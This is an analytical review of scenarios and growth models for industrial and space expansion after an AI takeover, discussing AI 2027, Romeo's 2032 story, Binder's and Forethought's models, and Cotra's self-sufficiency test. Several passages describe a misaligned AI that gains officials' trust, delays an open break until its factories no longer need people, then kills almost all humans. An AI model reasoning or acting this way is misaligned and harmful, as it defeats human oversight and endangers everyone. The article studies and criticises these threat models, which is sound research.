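# Industrial and Space Expansion After an AI Takeover: Scenarios, Growth Models and Criticisms

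## What the scenarios claim and how growth is measured

In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than humans hold lasting control over the world's resources and decisions. Much of the writing on the subject deals with how humans might lose or keep control. A smaller body of work covers what AI systems would build once they had control, and how quickly.

In the usual scenario, AI systems first gain control. They then automate physical production until mines, factories, power plants, robots and computers run and reproduce without human labour. This machine economy spreads over the Earth's usable surface and then into space, at first to collect more of the Sun's light and later to reach other stars. The forecast scenario AI 2027 presents one version as a dated narrative. These steps can overlap. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an Oxford institute, points out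 that many routes to takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. In that case, much of the factory building happens before the takeover and helps to cause it.

Discussions of this story often conflate three separate questions. Whether a takeover happens depends on alignment (whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended), security and politics. How fast production could grow afterwards is a question of engineering and economics, and depends on how long a set of machines takes to make another set. Whether an AI in control would want that growth depends on its goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that industry could grow very fast, and lists takeover separately as one of several dangers that might accompany that growth. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates growth rates for an automated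 economy that humans still control. Such figures could be right even without a takeover, and might not matter after one if the AI had no interest in factories.

Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a 2026 analysis of maximum growth rates, discussed the last of these questions. One reader asked who would be buying a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Another answered that someone building automated factories on an alien planet would not need the native animals as customers. The first reader replied that the question had been about an economy under human control. The distinction matters because growth under human control depends on what people want, or on what rival states and firms feel forced to build, while growth under an AI's control would depend on the AI's own goals, regardless of human demand.

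### The intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly as Binder defines it, is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out cost and require performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Cost matters a good deal for growth, since nobody would build millions of machine workers if each cost more than the person it replaced.

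Neither definition mentions a body. Binder argues that the system does not need one, because any system that could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. It could then run machinery once someone connected it to motors and grippers, on this argument. This is plausible, but it infers performance on building sites from performance at desk work, and nobody can test it until such a system exists.

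Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, though it need not involve deeper insight. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a system that is about as clever as the most capable human but thinks sixty times faster, copies itself at will and shares whatever one copy learns with all the others.

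An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. Those machines could then design still better ones. Whether this loop continues depends on the returns to research. According to 80,000 Hours, it continues if doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms while the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of the population of digital researchers then leads to another. Otherwise, the loop fades. Estimates from past research leave both possibilities open.

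An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production caused by automated factories and robots building more of themselves. Today a firm can spend its profits on more machines, but it cannot manufacture workers to run them, so past some point extra machines stand idle. Robots able to do any physical job would remove that limit. Forethought describes an array of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, where only the array as a whole could reproduce itself.

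Most accounts have the industrial explosion starting later and running more slowly, and Forethought gives several reasons. Cognitive tasks, at least those in AI research, should be easier to automate than physical ones because they are less varied, leave plenty of data in documents and screen recordings, and happen entirely on computers. The underlying technologies also improve at different speeds. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms every year or less, compared with perhaps every one to four years for robots. Finally, developers can run millions of copies of a newly trained AI system almost at once, whereas even with a perfected design for a humanoid robot, it would take years of building factories before a million of them existed.

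The argument from delay is the strongest of these. The figure for robot technology is a guess, and its range overlaps with the figure for chips. The ordering also assumes that AI research will accelerate itself. 80,000 Hours describes a second camp, mostly people with a background in economics, who doubt this and expect chips and robots to drive growth over five to twenty years. On that view, the two explosions would happen at roughly the same time. Binder's calculation assumes no superintelligence.

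### AI and robotics in late 2026

Cognitive automation is well under way, but physical automation of the relevant kind has hardly begun. Binder reported in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code and that AI systems had started to produce original proofs of long-open mathematical problems. He still judged those systems far from AGI. They were clumsy when left to run a small shop, and his attempts to automate his own job had failed. AI can do some tasks cheaply and well, such as coding, transcription and routine translation, but it is less able to do whole jobs.

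Robots trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Some hardware is already cheap, and the robot maker Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. The problem is that there are too few robots. In May 2025 Forethought estimated that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been produced, and found that the world's stock of robots of all kinds had taken six years to double. The humanoid total will have risen since, but in August 2026 Binder still described the output of robots able to stand in for workers as near zero.

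### Why not GDP

Economists usually measure growth by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces for final use. Under full automation, GDP could badly understate growth in physical output. Real GDP weights the growth of each good by its share of spending, and that share tends to shrink as machines make the good more cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of farming, which employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900, became vastly more productive, and now makes up less than one per cent of US GDP. If factory goods also fell to one per cent of spending, doubling the output of trucks, turbines, missiles and every other factory good in a year would add only about one percentage point to measured growth.

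GDP would be even harder to use as a measure after an AI takeover, because it is calculated from prices, which require buyers and sellers. An AI that ran the whole economy as one enterprise might have neither, but its output could still be measured in tonnes of steel, megawatts and robots. Binder prefers to measure physical output even for economies under human control, because military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much is built rather than what it sells for.

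Physical output is also hard to measure as a single quantity, because steel and robots share no natural unit. Binder uses US input-output tables, in which the government records, in dollars, what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The lack of a common physical unit matters little for the long-run growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* looks for the fastest balanced growth, in which every sector expands at the same rate, so steel, electricity or robots can each be used to measure it. During a build-out, sectors grow at different rates. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. The claim that "output doubles in a year" can therefore mean different things depending on which output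 is measured and at what stage.

Energy use is the most convenient measure for comparing economies that range from today's to one using a star's entire output, because the unit stays the same and physics sets upper limits. But it misses gains in efficiency. An economy that did twice as much with each watt, without using more energy, would show no growth.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity growing at a continuous rate *g* doubles in 0.693/*g* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A central result of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* is a maximum rate of 0.59 per year, which gives a doubling time of about 1.2 years. Because growth compounds within the year, this rate raises annual output by about 80 per cent. It requires the economy to reinvest everything it makes. If people consume part of the output, and save as much as a standard economic model predicts they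 would choose to, the rate falls to 0.32 and the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years. An AI in control of the economy, with no population to feed or house, could stay much closer to the maximum.

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant, and accelerating (or superexponential) when the doubling time gets shorter. The two are easy to confuse because exponential growth also adds more each year than the year before. According to Fortune (2026), the world passed 100 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2012 and needed ten years to deploy a terawatt (a thousand gigawatts). The next terawatt took less than three years, and the one after that, reached in 2026, took less than two. Solar capacity, which human workers built and installed, has still grown close to exponentially. A tenfold rise in ten years is 3.3 doublings, or one every three years. Going from one terawatt to two was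 another doubling in a little under three years, and going from two to three in just under two years gives a doubling time of at most 3.4 years.

### A scale of doublings

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* puts present world energy use at about 18 terawatts and estimates that solar panels covering all the land on Earth would produce about 6,000 terawatts. It assumes that sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, that panels convert a quarter of it, and that a further fifth is lost to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts per square metre. Going from 18 to 6,000 terawatts is an increase of about 333 times, or a little over 8 doublings.

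The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some 21 trillion times present energy use. Reaching it would take about 44 doublings, of which only the first 8 would fit on the Earth's land.

| Doubling time | Time to reach solar panels on all land (8.4 doublings) | Time to reach the Sun's full output (44.3 doublings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 8 months | 3.7 years |
| 1 year | 8.4 years | 44 years |
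| 20 years | 168 years | 885 years |

These entries show what a steady doubling time would imply if nothing interrupted it. They are not forecasts, and they leave out, for instance, the time it takes to haul material between planets. For comparison, Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on a physics blog, assumes that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, slightly below the 2.9 per cent it starts from. At 2.3 per cent, energy use doubles every 30 years, solar panels would cover the land in about 250 years, and energy use would match the Sun's output in roughly 1,330. The post offers this kind of calculation as a reason to think such growth must stop, while the scenarios of machine expansion use it to describe what machines might do at a much faster pace.

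Doubling or halving any of the end points changes the count by only one doubling. Penn State's *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization*, a university course page, gives world energy use in 2018 as 600 × 10^18 joules, or an average of 19 terawatts, and the sunlight reaching land as 36,000 terawatts. Panels with the efficiency and losses assumed above would turn that sunlight into about 7,200 terawatts, a quarter of a doubling more than the estimate in Part 4. The same page excludes about half the land as forest, ice or otherwise unsuitable, which removes one doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and using it at 10 per cent efficiency would raise energy consumption more than a billionfold. The figures used here give an increase of about two billion times, or 31 doublings.

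The table is more sensitive to the doubling time. An error of a factor of two in it halves or doubles every entry, and if growth accelerates, the entries no longer apply. Forethought suggests that the growth rate of robots might double after every one to five doublings in their number, as experience brings down the cost of making them. If it doubles after every three, starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the first eight take five years in total instead of eight. All 44 would fit into just under six years, with the last taking about half an hour. No mine or smelter could keep up with that, so well before the end, the speed of growth would depend on how fast machines can physically build their own replacements.

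## What the takeover scenarios show after humans lose control

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a machine economy that continues after the people who funded it are dead. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, until late 2027, then splits into "race" and "slowdown" endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as their best guess at one of many possible futures, and warn that their uncertainty grows as the story goes on.

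In the race ending of AI 2027, executives and officials come to trust OpenBrain's system Agent-5 so much that they almost always follow its advice, although its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. AI 2027 places humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027. The industrial build-up starts after that and continues with human consent for more than two years.

### The race ending as economic history

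By mid-2028 the United States and China are arming against each other. To arm faster, both governments create special economic zones, where they waive most regulation and an AI acts as central planner. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction. Most of the new industrial capacity is used to build more capacity, and the rest makes weapons or consumer goods.

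By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month. The zones would double in size in about a year if they had to supply themselves entirely, but they double faster because they can also buy from the ordinary economy.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems reach an agreement, and a joint successor that serves both replaces them, so no war interrupts construction. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded with robots and factories. New zones open around the world, which is easy to arrange because the early investors are now trillionaires. More of the output goes towards space exploration. People realise that they are obsolete. A few still sell things to the robot economy, and the rest either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on a generous basic income.

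By early 2030 the machine economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean. It also causes pollution, but governments and media are under the AI's influence, and the AI easily gets permission to expand onto land where people live. For about three months the AI builds around them and covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans are too much of an impediment and kills almost all of them. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

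Machines then spread through the solar system. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and turned it into rings of satellites around the Sun. Data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like rooms and approve of the results. The story ends before the machines reach the nearest star system, four light years away, or the edge of the galaxy, 25,000 light years away.

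### Assumptions behind the figures

The figure of a million robots a month is more plausible than it sounds. In notes to the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say it covers all the new kinds of robot, many of which are fixed machine tools or laboratory equipment. They also put the output of Tesla's Shanghai plant at 750,000 cars a year. At that rate, sixteen such plants would make a million units a month. This is far more than today's output of humanoid robots, but the world's carmakers already build several times as many vehicles.

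The speed of the change is harder to accept. AI 2027 models it on the Second World War, when governments had car factories switch to planes and tanks. In the scenario, existing factories switch to robots, which help build better factories, which make better robots. The conversion goes about five times faster than it did in the war, on the assumption that a million superintelligences run it. AI 2027 cites as support a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. It discounts this heavily, and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

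The authors are right to discount the data centre example, because builders assemble chips, transformers and cooling equipment that other factories have already made. The example is much weaker evidence of how fast a whole supply chain can switch to new products than of how fast good management can finish one site. The factor of five is a guess, and the authors say they are very uncertain about it.

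The main reference point for the one-year doubling time is a car factory, which makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. The authors write that they basically agree with Forethought's treatment of the subject, so the two estimates should not count as independent. Growth in the story then speeds up, by a total they put at about one and a half orders of magnitude over a few years. If today's economy doubles every twenty years, as they assume, that acceleration gives a doubling time of seven or eight months.

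Throughout the scenarios, AIs think much faster than they can build. AI 2027 assumes that copies of Agent-5 read, write and think about 200 times as fast as a person, so a century of internal history fits into six months. The factories take a year to double, which gives the AI the equivalent of two hundred years to plan the next step. Better ideas may shorten that year, but on these figures the AI spends most of its subjective time waiting for machines.

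The human economy matters most at the beginning, when the zones depend on its shipments and can dismantle its existing equipment for their own use. Later they make more of their own supplies and need more than people could sell them. The authors put the turning point roughly when the robot economy matches the human one in size and has to find its own raw materials and energy. By then its factories have already made large numbers of mining machines and solar panels to prepare for this. The authors do not expect materials to run out, because the AI would have found new deposits and new ways to work them, for instance on the seabed. When humans realise in late 2029 that they are obsolete, the remaining trade is marginal, such as people collecting old equipment and selling it for scrap.

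### Growth before the open break

About two and a half years pass between the loss of effective control and the killing. During that time, people finance the factories, do some of the construction and approve land use. The AI does not need to seize an industrial base because governments and investors are building one for it as fast as they can.

The AI also has a reason to wait. According to the notes, starting to colonise space a few years later would only slightly reduce what it could eventually reach. Moving too early might let humans stop it for good, while they still have nuclear weapons and greater physical capabilities. So an AI with very long-term goals would prefer to act once its factories can run without people. This account of its motive is coherent, but it depends on the AI caring about the distant future and being patient enough to wait for it.

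The scenario's best-known numbers therefore come from an economy that still includes people. Production of a million robots a month and a doubling time of about a year are both figures for the end of 2028, when human workers, suppliers and investors are all still contributing. For the period after mid-2030, the scenario gives only one quantity, the trillions of tons in orbit by 2035, and no separate growth rate.

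### Whether the story matches its own numbers

The growth described for 2028 seems too slow to produce the scenes set in 2030. If robot production doubled every seven or eight months, it would rise less than fourfold in the roughly fourteen months between the end of 2028 and early 2030, to under four million robots a month. That would be a very large industry, but it would still make fewer units than today's car industry, and it is difficult to see how it could fill large parts of the ocean.

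A calculation based on energy gives a similar result. Even if the robot economy already used as much energy by the end of 2028 as the whole world does today, its energy use would have to double a little over eight more times to match the output of solar panels covering all the land. Reaching that scale by early 2030 would require doubling about every seven weeks. The oceans have more than twice the area of the land, so "large parts" of them could easily equal the land in area. Floating factories might be far apart, though, and the text does not give their density.

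The authors also consider much faster growth. They note that plants and insects can double in weeks, and imagine an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The scenes set in 2030 fit a doubling time of weeks better than one of a year. The figures for 2028 seem best treated as the authors' estimate, and the filled oceans as an illustration of where such growth leads.

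The 2035 figure of several trillion tons is large by industrial standards but tiny by astronomical ones. The Shanghai plant, at its cited output of about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, would need some 670,000 years to produce a trillion tons. If the satellites are solar collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, a trillion tons of them would catch about eight times as much sunlight as the Earth does, or only about four billionths of the Sun's output.

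### The same factories under human control

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain returns to a weaker system whose reasoning people can monitor, and a small committee of executives and officials ends up in charge of an obedient superintelligence. Rockets launch in this ending too. China's AI, which does not answer to humans, receives some deep-space resources in return for cooperating. People have to decide collectively who will own the rest, and AI 2027's notes list property rights in space among the choices left to governments.

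The notes on factory conversion, the car plant, raw materials and the acceleration of growth are almost word for word the same in both endings of *AI 2027*, so the industrial path in the scenario does not depend on who is in control. This is a choice in how the scenario was written, so it is not evidence that control makes no difference. People who stayed in charge could decide to build more slowly.

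The AI Futures Project later wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario that recommends a course of action and includes no takeover. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it begins on a timeline similar to that of the team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and then departs from it. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and governments agree on severe limits to AI progress and robot production.

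Growth remains extraordinary even with a decade of deliberate restraint. A reader who commented on the announcement quoted a footnote that has world GDP growing by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. This is evidently a slip for 200 times, since the same footnote has the average person's real wealth rising by about 200 times. A 200-fold increase in ten years means that GDP doubles about every sixteen months. That is only about a third longer than the one-year doubling time in the race ending, even though GDP may understate physical growth. The speed of growth in these scenarios therefore depends much more on the team's beliefs about automated factories than on an AI being in command.

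### Scenarios by other authors

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Romeo, 2025) also has two endings, one with an AI in control and one with the Chinese government in control. Romeo, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote the story in three days and calls the endings weak.

In the first ending, an American company trains a superintelligence to love humans, but this affection turns out to be a small part of what it wants, and its developers lose control of it. For some months it gives people many inventions, including an end to death. Then it loses interest in them, and Romeo compares them to toys that a child has outgrown. The AI sends out self-replicating space probes, which build copies of themselves from material they find at their destination. The probes turn planets and stars into a material on which the AI can simulate worlds that satisfy its values. People live undisturbed for about a century, until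 the AI converts the solar system too.

This ending contains no growth figures, and its one date conflicts with the order of events. The probes consume "eventually whole galaxies" before one happens to pass near the Earth again. Even at the speed of light, a probe that leaves and returns within a hundred years can travel at most fifty light years out. That range includes many nearby stars, but the edge of our galaxy is 25,000 light years away. Either the Earth has much longer than a century, or the AI converts it long before using up any galaxy.

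In the other ending, China defeats the United States and keeps control of its superintelligence. In late 2035 the government gives the superintelligence a network of nearly a billion robots, which it uses to create an economy where robots, drones and computing power all double every month, twelve times as fast as in *AI 2027*. Romeo mentions new mining techniques and advances in materials science and physics, but does not derive the doubling time. Three months of such growth would bring the total to about eight billion robots, roughly one for every person alive, and a full year would bring it to about four trillion.

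The billion robots that exist in 2035, before this explosion, also need explaining. Romeo estimates that manufacturers made two or three thousand humanoids in 2024 and ten to twenty thousand in 2025. If the billion robots are mostly humanoids, their number has to grow about 50,000-fold in ten years, doubling every seven or eight months. People still run the factories for most of that time. If the billion includes simpler machines, the growth could be much slower.

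Afterwards China turns the Earth into a museum, makes Mars habitable and expands into other galaxies. It keeps 90 per cent of these galaxies according to the main text, or 95 per cent according to the summary, and gives the rest to the other people of the world. Romeo explains that China keeps control in this branch because AI develops more slowly there, and does not mean to suggest that China would be better at preventing a takeover.

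Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on dates and rates. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains a scenario in which humanity goes extinct, but in an online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they say it is not a prediction. They argue that each step in such a story may be plausible by itself, but that even a few steps together make the whole path unlikely. They think the outcome can still be easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it.

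Predicting the outcome without predicting how it is reached is a reasonable way to argue about who would prevail. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare their task to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player, and in chess one can often name the winner without being able to guess a single move. But this approach does not help predict growth rates, because whether factories double in a month or in ten years is part of how the outcome is reached.

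In a separate essay, first posted on Twitter, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a later stage in which superintelligences surround the Sun with a Dyson shell, an enclosure that captures its light. By simple geometry, the Earth takes up only 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sky as seen from the Sun, so a gap that let sunlight through to it would lose the builders less than a billionth of their energy. He expects them to refuse to leave one, so that the Earth would receive only light that the shell had already turned into infrared. This expectation is a claim about the builders' motives. *AI 2027*, by contrast, allows in a note on space colonisation that an AI that considered the Earth special could preserve it and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead.

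| Scenario | When humans become dispensable | How fast industry grows | What happens to Earth | What happens in space | What happens to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Late 2029 | Doubles in about a year or less from the end of 2028 | Factories and solar panels, then laboratories and data centres | Trillions of tons of satellites around the Sun by 2035 | The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 and keeps brain scans |
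| Romeo, AI in control | No date, but superintelligence arrives in summer 2033 | No figure | Stays habitable for about a century, then the AI converts it | Probes convert planets, stars and eventually galaxies | Live on until the AI converts the Earth |
| Romeo, China in control | No date, but an AI runs nearly a billion robots in late 2035 | Doubles every month | Becomes a museum | China takes 90 or 95 per cent of the galaxies it can acquire | Survive, most with a share of the galaxies |
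| Yudkowsky on the Dyson shell | No date | No figure | Loses its direct sunlight | A shell surrounds the Sun | Cannot pay the builders to let sunlight through |

Only two of these accounts give a growth rate, and only *AI 2027* supports its rate with an argument. Romeo asserts a monthly doubling without arguing for it, and only in the ending where humans stay in control. The ending where the AI takes over gives no growth rate.

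The agreement between the scenarios is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because a small, overlapping group of people worked on them. Romeo contributed to *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, also worked on *Plan A*, commented on the endings of the 2032 story and wrote an explanation for one of them.

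## From human workers to a self-sufficient machine economy

An AI that gained control of the world today would depend on people to keep it running. Chips fail, transformers burn out, and power stations need fuel and spare parts. People do most of the repairs, and also mine the copper, refine the silicon and drive the trucks that make repairs possible. If they all stopped working, the AI would lose its power supply long before it could build a replacement workforce. In *AI 2027*, the AI avoids this by waiting until its factories can run without human workers.

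Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a test for this turning point in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the equipment that supports it, from chip factories and power stations to the robots that maintain them, so it cannot pass the test on ability alone. An AI might know how to run a power grid through robots, but if human crews still do the work and few robots exist, the grid would fail soon after the crews died.

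Even to keep running, the AIs would need many robots to repair and eventually replace buildings, cables and generators. Making more copies of themselves would be harder. At first they could make their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over many doublings they would also have to find new sources of energy and ore, and cope with the heat and pollution from their industry.

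A takeover does not require a self-sufficient machine economy. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly hold firm control of the world while people still did key physical jobs for them. But the AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they could kill everyone and survive.

### When machines could manage alone

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are personal judgements rather than the results of a model.

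Much of the disagreement is about robot bodies. Lee points out that a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move in many ways, and that picking something up without crushing it is still hard for machines. Cotra suspects that poor control holds robots back more than poor hardware does. People can do a lot with crude substitutes for hands, which supports her view. Binder notes that amputees farm and weld with hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have also handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s.

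Durability may matter more. On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Lee imagines a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. By then it would have done about $5,000 worth of work, a sixth of its price, so whether it is worth building would depend on the cost of the repair.

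Lee also expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time. A simple machine bolted to the floor can often do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, if a person carries the parts to it. Firms would then automate 95 to 99 per cent of each job and hire people for the rest. Binder considers this remaining human work a minor problem. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one.

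People can do the tasks that machines cannot, as long as they cooperate and can reach the work. Without people, an AI could not run a supply chain that was only 95 per cent automated unless it found a way around every remaining task. An economy could therefore grow very fast for years before it became self-sufficient.

The two also disagree about how quickly firms adopt machines that work. Lee cites Starship, whose delivery robots carried lunches around a university campus six years ago and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still haven't spread that widely. His interviewer, Clara Collier, replied that the incentive to automate a chip factory is much stronger than the incentive to automate lunch deliveries. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI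 industry by more than a couple of years. Cotra's view is more convincing for chip factories and data centres than for the thousands of ordinary suppliers they depend on.

### AI-directed human labour

While robots are scarce, an AI could raise production by managing people better. Forethought treats this as the first of three stages of an industrial explosion. In the second stage, robots replace human workers and the factories as a whole can reproduce themselves. In the third, microscopic machines do the building.

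In the first stage, manual workers wear phones or other sensors, and an AI watches what they do and advises them as they work. It also uses the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinates large numbers of people on complicated projects. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start early. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 directs workers in the special economic zones in much the same way.

Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three factors. The first is a doubling from more productive workers. Labourers in the United States earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The wage range is weak evidence, because its top is only a third above its midpoint and pay also varies with place and experience. The studies within firms are better evidence, but the best workers may be stronger, more practised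 or more motivated than their colleagues. Good instructions could help an inexperienced electrician a great deal with an unfamiliar fault, but they would probably help a bricklayer much less.

The second factor is a tripling of productivity from better organisation, based on top firms being about three times as productive as the average. But top firms may also have newer machines, better products and better staff. AI could provide good management almost at once, but someone would still have to build the newer machines, and the first factor already includes the gain from better staff.

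The third is another doubling, as office workers who lose their jobs to AI take up manual work. Rich countries employ far more people in services than in manufacturing, so there would be enough people. They would need tools, materials and somewhere to work, but many could work night shifts in existing factories. That makes the doubling fairly plausible for manufacturing, at least where suppliers can deliver enough parts.

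Multiplied together, the factors give a 12-fold increase in output, which Forethought rounds to 10. If each gain were half as large, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would rise 4.5-fold.

The timing of the tenfold rise is more doubtful than its size. According to a second version of the research note from Forethought, it could happen "within a few years". Ten times as many trucks and bridges would take roughly ten times as much steel and much more electricity, unless AI found ways to use much less of both. In Binder's model of the transition to an automated economy, electricity output takes about four years to double even if labour costs nothing, so extra labour alone would not be enough. With construction delays included, output takes six or seven years to quadruple. A rise of two to four times over that period seems easier to defend than a tenfold one.

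### Converting factories in wartime

The wartime conversion that *AI 2027* takes as its model was fast. Carmakers in the United States built more than three million cars in 1941. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and carmakers built fewer than a thousand cars in 1943 and 1944 combined. Their plants made tanks, engines and aircraft parts instead. American aircraft production doubled from about 48,000 in 1942 to about 96,000 in 1944. Total aircraft weight grew even faster because more of the later aircraft were heavy bombers.

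The number of aircraft took two years to double, even with a wartime government prepared to pay almost any price. Forethought gives about the same doubling time for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars in peacetime. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan shows why. Ford started building the plant in spring 1941, completed few aircraft in 1942, and reached the full rate of about one bomber an hour only in 1944. The fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027* would cut those three years to about seven months.

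The comparison has several weaknesses. Willow Run was a new plant, so its history is partly about construction, not just conversion. The United States also entered the war after a long depression, with idle workers and factories to put to use. And conversion can happen only once, so when every car factory makes robots, further growth requires new factories, mines and power stations.

Robot production might also grow faster than bomber production did during the war, because robots can work in the factories that make robots and can build power stations. Making more bombers did not add to the next year's production capacity.

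Binder's transition model suggests that reusing old equipment would help less than the wartime example implies. The model starts with about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment in the United States and lets a planner dismantle any of it for parts. Doing so brings forward growth in electricity output by a few months at most, because most of these assets are already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Retooling car plants might speed up production of the first robots considerably but still do little for the economy as a whole.

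### Binder's model of the build-up

Binder has modelled how an economy like today's could turn into one that reproduces itself. The simplest version has an autonomous sector, which uses no human labour and reinvests everything it makes, and an ordinary economy that invests in it:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

Here *K* is the value of the autonomous sector's machines and buildings, and *g* is the maximum balanced growth rate, also called the Von Neumann growth rate. *Y* is the ordinary economy's annual output, which the model holds constant, and *s* is the share of it that investors put into the new sector. If the sector starts from nothing, then after *t* years

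*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the autonomous sector makes as much as the ordinary economy. If it takes *c* dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, this happens when *K* reaches *cY*, after

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gc*/*s*)

Americans invest about 13 per cent of GDP in physical capital. If they put all of that into the autonomous sector, total output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent of GDP, doubling would take about twelve years. The difference is only about seven years because, after the first few years, the sector itself builds most of the new machines.

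This version treats capital as uniform and assumes the ordinary economy can supply it on demand. But the United States makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods for rapid growth. A more detailed version therefore divides the economy into 71 sectors. A planner decides how much each sector produces and where to build new capacity, while keeping consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months, because they start small and the planner can direct resources to them. Electricity grows slowly, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital.

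| Assumptions | Years until electricity output doubles | Until it quadruples | Until it reaches eight times the present level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour costs nothing, factories keep their present hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and chips replace workers at their estimated cost, factories keep their present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and chips at the same cost, factories run all day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

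The cost of robots and computers hardly affects these times. Working hours matter much more. The figures in the table assume that every new factory starts production immediately. With an average delay of a few months between investment and production, the 2.4 years in the last row become about four. If people save half of GDP and the delay is half a year, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Saving more than about 70 per cent of GDP makes no difference, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster.

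Binder expects that in a market economy the build-up would begin with a boom. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would initially cost more. Factories would plausibly hire more people while the boom lasted, which would support Forethought's assumption that office workers could move into manual jobs.

All these figures count from full automation. The model assumes that AI and robots can already do every job, and it leaves out the time needed to learn how to build with them. It could also overstate the delay, since the economy might already have moved towards robots and heavy industry by then. One reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair, and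 it also applies to the timing of full automation.

The model assumes a single planner, which suits an AI in control better than it suits a market economy. It also assumes that consumption never falls, which is less suitable for an AI in control because the AI might let people's living standards collapse. The model does not show how much time the AI would gain by doing so.

### The supply of robots

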